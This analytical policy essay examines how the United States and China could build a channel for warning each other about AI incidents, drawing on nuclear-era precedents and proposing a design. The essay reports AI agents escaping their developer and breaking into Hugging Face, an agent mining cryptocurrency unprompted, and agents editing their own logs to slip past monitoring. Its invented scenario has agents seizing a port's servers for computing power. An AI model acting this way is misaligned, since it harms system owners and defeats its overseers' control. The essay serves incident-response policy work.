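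Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to stop it producing illegal content and to inform the authorities, and similar duties apply to deepfakes (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, 2025). Illegal content in China includes a good deal of political speech. In a September 2026 essay, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using AI-generated material to spread political rumours. If Beijing alerted Washington to a chatbot producing such rumours, American officials would see it as a request for censorship.

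The United States and China disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. American agencies treat it as theft when Chinese firms do it to American models without permission, but China's commerce ministry has defended the method as standard industry practice. So one government might consider an event an attack while the other doesn't count it as an incident.

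Even the vocabulary causes trouble, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The Trump administration has deliberately separated the two ideas. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that "safety" suggests a danger both countries share, whereas "security" suggests an advantage one country can gain over the other. A Chinese official who proposes talks on AI *anquan* could mean either, so the translator has to choose one of the English words.

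China and the United States agree more about AI systems that escape human control. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". China's official AI safety framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The US definition of a control incident covers many of the same risks. Even if their officials disagree about rumours and distillation, both countries would probably count an agent breaking into a hospital without instructions as an incident.

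### Which agencies would speak for each country

Asia Society blames bureaucracy as well as distrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can give orders.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | CAISI, and Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
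| Responding to computer intrusions | CISA, NSA | The Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and the response centre CNCERT/CC |
| Intelligence | NSA and other agencies | Ministry of State Security |
| Industry and technology controls | Commerce Department | Industry ministry, economic planning commission and commerce ministry |
| Talking to the other country | Treasury, State Department | Foreign ministry, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade team |

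An American official who wanted to warn China about an AI incident could call the foreign ministry, which is used to dealing with foreign governments but, according to Asia Society, lacks the rank and technical knowledge to direct other agencies. The Cyberspace Administration has authority over companies' AI services, but it also runs online censorship. The Ministry of State Security has the expertise to understand an intrusion, but it is the agency American officials would least want to discuss one with.

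The two countries' technical bodies are also different kinds of organization. CAISI is a government agency whose staff test models. The nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for an American agency.

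In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. A Chinese scientist who had spent a year getting to know a CAISI counterpart couldn't be sure that person would still be there, or still be free to talk.

Asia Society was writing before President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October. The force may have narrowed the gap on the American side, because its leaders answer directly to him, but having an intelligence chief as its chair is unlikely to reassure China. More than a month later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel.

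China could create a similar body. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said the Communist Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, a type of body the party often uses to coordinate several ministries. Xi Jinping chairs many of these groups himself. Such a group would give American officials someone with authority to talk to, though perhaps not someone they could reach quickly in an emergency.

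Chinese and American companies also disclose problems to different people. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025) reviewed 30 AI companies in the two countries and found that 60% of the American firms published detailed information about new risks from their products, while none of the Chinese firms did. The American Security Project campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it has a reason to stress the contrast, but a gap that wide would be hard to attribute to that motive alone.

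However, a company that publishes nothing may still report incidents to its government. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), binding Chinese rules, including those on incident reporting, give Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some indicators. Chinese companies also sometimes disclose incidents publicly. For example, Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to.

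The Chinese and American governments have unequal reasons to use a private incident channel. Chinese officials can learn much about American accidents from what OpenAI and Anthropic publish, so they would gain relatively little from the channel. American officials can read much less about Chinese accidents and would gain more, unless China sent them only what it was willing to publish anyway. However, American researchers can download and test many of the best Chinese models without asking, because those models are open-weight.

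### How Chinese analysts explain the reluctance

Chinese writers on the subject acknowledge that their government is wary. An article on China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, explains that when distrust is deep, formal cooperation on sensitive technology often appears in China to carry more risk than benefit. It argues for limited cooperation based on a shared understanding of risk, because waiting for real trust would be unrealistic.

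Some of China's wariness comes from being behind. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that China has long resisted talks with the United States in fields where it thinks it is weaker, and worries that safety is a pretext for keeping it behind. Chinese state media dismissed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a global slowdown as a ploy to hold China back. China would have the same fear about an American warning that a popular training method was dangerous. This obstacle should weaken as Chinese models improve. One adviser to the Chinese government said that Beijing may no longer see a need to link talks on AI to supplies of American chips.

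Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts more weight on politics than on technical difficulty. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. She writes that experts need to meet without fearing damage to their employers or difficulty travelling. An American researcher may worry about losing government work, and a Chinese one about losing a visa. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda for the renewed talks, which left the Americans to suggest most of the topics.

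Seth Center, who led the US team at the 2024 talks on AI, said that China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject that changes so quickly. A Chinese official who is only allowed to read out an approved text can't answer an unexpected question about an accident that happened that morning.

Xiao's strongest argument for sharing is that withholding information can also be dangerous. An AI system's unintended cyber action could look like a deliberate attack, and a government with little time to decide and little trust in its rival might retaliate. She also points out that a Chinese product helped to deal with an American accident without either government arranging it, when Hugging Face used an open model from Z.ai to help contain the OpenAI agents.

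Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks the two sides don't need to trust each other before setting up an alert system, as long as they recognise that they share a vulnerability. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai is less hopeful. He expected the two governments to share somewhat more information but thought anything more concrete might need "some accident or crisis". They could both be right, because officials often notice a shared vulnerability only after something has gone wrong.

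### When a warning is worth its cost

A simple model shows why a government might refuse to send a full report and still be willing to send a short alert. All of the numbers here are invented. A state sends a warning if:

chance that the warning averts shared harm × size of that harm > cost of disclosure

Suppose that a dangerous fault threatens both countries with 100 units of harm. A full report, with logs and causes, has a 10% chance of preventing that harm. But it also reveals the sender's capabilities, helps foreign spies and invites sanctions, which together do the sender 15 units of harm. A bare alert that lists only what to look for and what to switch off has a 6% chance of preventing the fault's harm, and does the sender only 4 units of harm.

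| Message | Expected benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 15 | Stay silent |
| Bare alert | 0.06 × 100 = 6 | 4 | Send |
| Full report, if the rival reliably forgoes sanctions | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 9 | Send |
| Bare alert, if the rival believes only half of such alerts | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 4 | Stay silent |

Removing details lowers the benefit by two-fifths and the cost by almost three-quarters. At these costs, the bare alert is worth sending once the harm exceeds about 67, and the full report once it exceeds 150. The alert remains the better choice until the harm reaches 275, when the report's extra chance of success makes up for its extra cost. A rival that accepts only a complete account will therefore usually receive no information.

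The model simplifies a lot. For example, it counts harm to both countries, but a selfish government would count only harm to its own. If half of the harm would fall on the rival, a selfish government would value the alert at 3 and stay silent. A government that would welcome harm to its rival would need an even stronger reason to send the alert.

It also leaves out the danger that Xiao describes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the rival will trace the agent, mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, with damage worth 500. Preventing this misunderstanding is worth another 10, which is enough to justify the full report. A bare alert might not be convincing enough to prevent it. So a state has more reason to give details when its agent is already inside the rival's networks than when it has only found a fault at home.

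Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. A state may send a warning that harms its own interests today because it hopes to receive one next year, or hold one back because its last warning led to sanctions. Each state also consists of several agencies with different interests. The intelligence service is harmed when a warning reveals a secret, while the hospitals and power companies that benefit from the warning may not be represented when the decision is made.

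Finally, officials don't know the numbers that the table relies on. In the table, whether to share an alert depends on whether it has a 6% or a 3% chance of preventing harm, and an official on duty at midnight could not tell which is correct.

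## Setting up an incident channel between rivals, with the United States and China as the case

Rival governments can agree in advance which events they will warn each other about, so that a duty officer doesn't have to weigh the drawbacks of sending a warning during an incident. The United States and China have agreed that they want a channel for such warnings, but have not said publicly how it will work.

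### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

The plan grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China's foreign ministry announced after the visit that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also promised talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

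On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan as part of a round of trade talks and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not discussed and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

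Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its three sentences on AI, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, planned another exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

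The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same as the American one. It is the seventh of eight items, between one on cooperation against drugs and one on two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together. The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout, although the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". It also puts the next exchange "in November" rather than "by" November. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

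Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also published no response times and named no agency to answer the line. Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was warier, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

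### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, but warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

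A week later, the public still didn't know what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to the outlet's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The main result Bessent announced afterwards concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Those are different promises, since most military decisions are not major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding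 will work.

The leaders discussed AI in November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. There is no public sign that specialists held a separate session of the dialogue or that anyone has activated the incident channel, though the specialists may have met privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What nuclear rivals promised to tell each other

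The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in Washington on 30 September 1971, while they were supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. It has four main parts:

- Each country notifies the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war.
- The country whose weapon is involved tries at once to make it harmless or destroy it.
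- Each gives notice if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.
- Each gives advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other.

For urgent messages they would mainly use the hotline they had set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

No public record shows either country using the clause on accidental detonation, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. Some scares also went badly. On 9 November 1979, training data made American warning computers show a Soviet attack. The error was already in the newspapers when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter five days later.

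Routine technical messages have a better record, and they can continue through a political dispute if both sides find them useful. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night and have exchanged thousands of notices about missile launches and inspections. When Russia suspended its part in the last big nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

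An AI agreement needs an equivalent of the second promise on the list. A government that warns a rival about an escaped AI agent should also make the agent's operator stop it.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who at first denied knowing of any accident. The Soviet news agency announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

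Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect on 27 October 1986. A country that has an accident must notify "forthwith" any country the radiation may reach, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, the place and what it knows about the cause and the likely spread of the radiation. It must also answer other countries' questions promptly. Every member must name a contact point.

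The duty is binding, but it has gaps. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. It applies only to releases that could affect safety in another country, and the country where the accident happened is usually the first to judge whether a release qualifies. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident at the plant, and the agency had no power to inspect it.

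Sweden's part in the story is the most useful for AI because the people who first noticed the accident lived in another country and needed someone in Moscow who would answer a question.

### Maritime talks and unanswered calls

China and the United States have their own precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which they signed in January 1998. Officers meet regularly under the agreement to discuss how ships and aircraft can avoid accidents, but it does not provide an emergency line.

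On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Officers discussed the collision under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) that September, about five months after the crew's release.

The emergency lines worked no better. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered both after the collision and after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The United States said the bombing was a mistake. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton by telephone until a week later.

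A separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice before a call. It went unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China cancelled a meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement over Pelosi's visit, and those talks did not resume until April 2024.

The telephones probably worked on all these occasions. Chinese leaders may have needed time to agree on a position, or they may have stayed silent to show anger. Better equipment wouldn't solve either problem. A channel for AI incidents has to let a junior officer confirm that a message has arrived without seeming to forgive the other side.

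### Sharing the idea of a safety lock but not the design

Rivals have sometimes gone beyond warnings and considered sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, so that nobody could arm one without authorisation. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

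They were less willing to share the details. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused a Chinese request for help with such locks, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear arsenal but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

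The same division could work for AI. An American office could tell China that a developer's monitoring failed because agents could edit their own logs, and that a separate record of network traffic would have shown what the agents did. Chinese engineers could then build their own system for recording traffic. Sending them the American monitoring software would reveal much more.

### Proposals for a channel and a dialogue

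Two of the more detailed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled on the MMCA. It would have four functions:

1. Developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
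3. Establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier US–China talks that such forums last when they meet regularly, have a narrow scope and benefit both sides.

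Elmgren and Koh propose an emergency line for voluntary notices about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. The notices would contain only technical facts, not intelligence or accusations. The governments would use other channels for attacks that one blames on the other. Between emergencies, the two sides would exchange routine messages to keep the line working. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run it, because disputes between governments often disrupt military contacts first.

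Another approach starts with experts outside government. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought American and Chinese specialists together to discuss AI and security, and the participants have worked on a shared glossary. The glossary is a modest step, but officials will need agreed definitions before an emergency because they can't write good ones during one.

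The Institute for Security and Technology, which studies new threats to security, takes a middle position. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis occurs. The institute is also developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to prevent conflicts from starting or growing.

| Proposal | What it adds | Who takes part | Main weakness |
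|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Definitions, procedures and reviews | Officials, companies and some military staff | China suspended the talks it copies for over a year and a half |
| Elmgren and Koh's channel | Urgent warnings | Civilian agencies | Either side can choose not to use it |
| Brookings and Tsinghua's exchange | Shared vocabulary and personal contacts | Experts outside government | They can't warn anyone on a government's behalf |
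| Kelly and colleagues' habit of talking | Familiarity before a crisis | The two governments | Regular talks can continue for years without an agreed procedure |

The September agreement already contains a dialogue and a channel, so the governments don't have to choose between the two IAPS proposals. They should build the emergency line first, because it needs only a short form and two duty desks. Choosing the members of a forum with several subgroups could easily take up the forum's first year.

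### The case against talking

Sceptics can point out that talks between the two countries have produced few results. American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi extended this principle to other military action. Neither agreement came with a published way to check compliance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that their September summit also brought no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups it established.

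China may also demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that it has done so with earlier arrangements, and argue that the best protection against this is for both governments to feel equally exposed. That will be harder while the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, because a tariff dispute could stop it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

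Safety talks also risk giving away secrets. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They were arguing in favor of talks, but their argument could give Chinese officials a reason to disclose nothing. Some Chinese commentators already suspected that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times 2026).

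These objections are much stronger against a broad exchange on testing methods than against a short warning that an AI agent is loose in someone's network. If nobody answers the warning, the sender has lost little. The greater danger is that officials will trust the channel too much and wait for a call on it when they should also be calling the embassy.

### Eight design choices

Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". The Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified. Neither would an agent that had just escaped and done no damage yet, although a warning is most useful at that stage. A simpler test would cover an agent active without permission on systems in the other country, an escaped agent that its operator can't stop, and the theft of a leading model's weights. Officers should be able to send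 a message marked "unexplained", as the 1971 agreement allowed, because they often won't know at first whether an AI system is responsible.

Each country needs one desk for sending incident reports, staffed at all hours by someone who can read a server log. For the United States, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which already runs the country's nuclear notification centre, with technical help from CAISI. The Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led for the United States so far, but his department has no obvious reason to employ people who can analyse a break-in at any hour. Either desk should be able to start an exchange, including by asking a question, because at Hugging Face, as at Chernobyl, the people affected noticed before the people responsible said anything.

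The first message about an incident should fit on one page, in both languages, with translations of the main terms agreed in advance. It should give the time, the network addresses involved, whether the agents are still running, what to switch off, and what the sender doesn't know or has left out. It should contain only text, with no programs or links.

A reasonable deadline for reporting an event would be one hour from the moment the desk learns of it. "Immediately" and "forthwith" leave too much room for argument. Nobody can enforce the deadline in a voluntary scheme, but a fixed limit makes it clear when a report is late.

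*Acknowledgement.* The officer who receives a message should confirm it within 15 minutes, without asking anyone's permission. Backup contacts help when someone misses a call by accident. If three people each miss one call in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the same call once in 1,000. But extra contacts don't help if a leader has ordered everyone not to answer. To give leaders less reason to do so, the governments should agree that an acknowledgement means only that the message arrived. They could also make acknowledgement binding and leave the rest of the arrangement voluntary.

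The recipient will immediately have follow-up questions. The desks should allow three kinds of reply: an answer, "we don't know yet" and "we won't say". An open refusal is better than an evasive answer because the recipient knows to look elsewhere. A rival could use questions to learn about the sender's defences, so questions should cover only what the recipient needs to know to stop the harm.

Each side should promise not to use the other's messages to justify sanctions on the company involved, embarrass the sender or break into the systems described. Neither side can verify that the other is keeping this promise. False alarms are easier to deal with. The recipient should check a warning against its own logs before shutting anything down, and the two desks should review each year's messages together and note which were wrong.

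Operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour. The AI desks could exchange a test message once a day at a random time and rehearse a full incident twice a year. At least one rehearsal should fall on a public holiday in one of the countries. The desks should agree in writing to continue tests during political disputes, so that a missed test would be an early sign that the line had become unreliable.

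### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company in Seattle is testing AI agents one night in January. Some of the agents get onto the internet, look for more computing power and find it in the servers that schedule the cranes at the port of Ningbo, in eastern China. The table assumes that both governments have adopted the design above. Washington is 13 hours behind Ningbo, and Seattle is 16 hours behind.

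| Hours since the agents got in | Time in Washington / Ningbo | What happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 02:00 / 15:00 | The agents take over the port's servers | Nobody at the company notices |
| 2 | 04:00 / 17:00 | The cranes stop | The port's engineers take it for an ordinary fault |
| 3 | 05:00 / 18:00 | The port reports an intrusion, and officials trace it to an American cloud company | They conclude that the US government is attacking |
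| 4 | 06:00 / 19:00 | The Chinese desk asks the American desk about it, and gets an acknowledgement within 15 minutes | Beijing forbids the question, to hide what it has detected |
| 5 | 07:00 / 20:00 | The American desk asks large developers to search their logs | It is 4 a.m. in Seattle, and nobody has to reply |
| 8 | 10:00 / 23:00 | The company finds a match and cuts the agents' connection, and the American desk tells China | The company's lawyers hold up the news |
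| 10 | 12:00 / 01:00 | The Chinese desk asks whether copies are running elsewhere, and the reply is "we don't know yet" | Chinese officials take this for evasion |
| 12 | 14:00 / 03:00 | Engineers find a copy at a second port, and the company explains how to stop it | Export controls delay the explanation |
| 24 | 02:00 / 15:00 | The cranes are working, and both governments publish the same basic facts | One of them blames the other first |

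The most dangerous period is from hour 3 to hour 8. Chinese officials can see a stopped port and American addresses, but for five hours they have no explanation. American officials can't send one through the channel until the company has searched its records, but they can confirm that someone in Washington has read the question and is looking for the answer. That may persuade a general to wait, though it may not if the two countries are already in a crisis over Taiwan.

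The step at hour 5 depends on American law, because if the American desk can't require developers to answer, it may have nothing to tell China by evening. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but recommend starting on the channel now because building both will take time. They are right, because the exchange in this example begins with a question from China, the victim, which it could ask even if no American company had ever filed a report.

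At hour 8 the American desk will want to add that no government agency directed the agents. China can't check that, but if the message gives the exact minute at which the company cut the connection, the port's engineers can see whether the intruders' traffic stopped then. A match would show that the company had found the right agents, without revealing any of its records. It would not prove that the company was acting alone, and a suspicious official might say that an attacker could also stop at a planned time.

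The second copy, at hour 12, is the easiest thing to miss. Once the cranes restart, the port will want to wipe its servers and the company will want to announce that it has dealt with the problem. Both desks should keep the case open until each country's engineers have searched for copies and the company has accounted for every agent in the test.

If the countries were reversed, the log search at hour 5 would probably go faster, because the Chinese government could order a Chinese company to search its logs. But if the agents had escaped through an unpublished software flaw, the company could not lawfully describe the flaw to the American desk unless China had already made an exception for emergencies.
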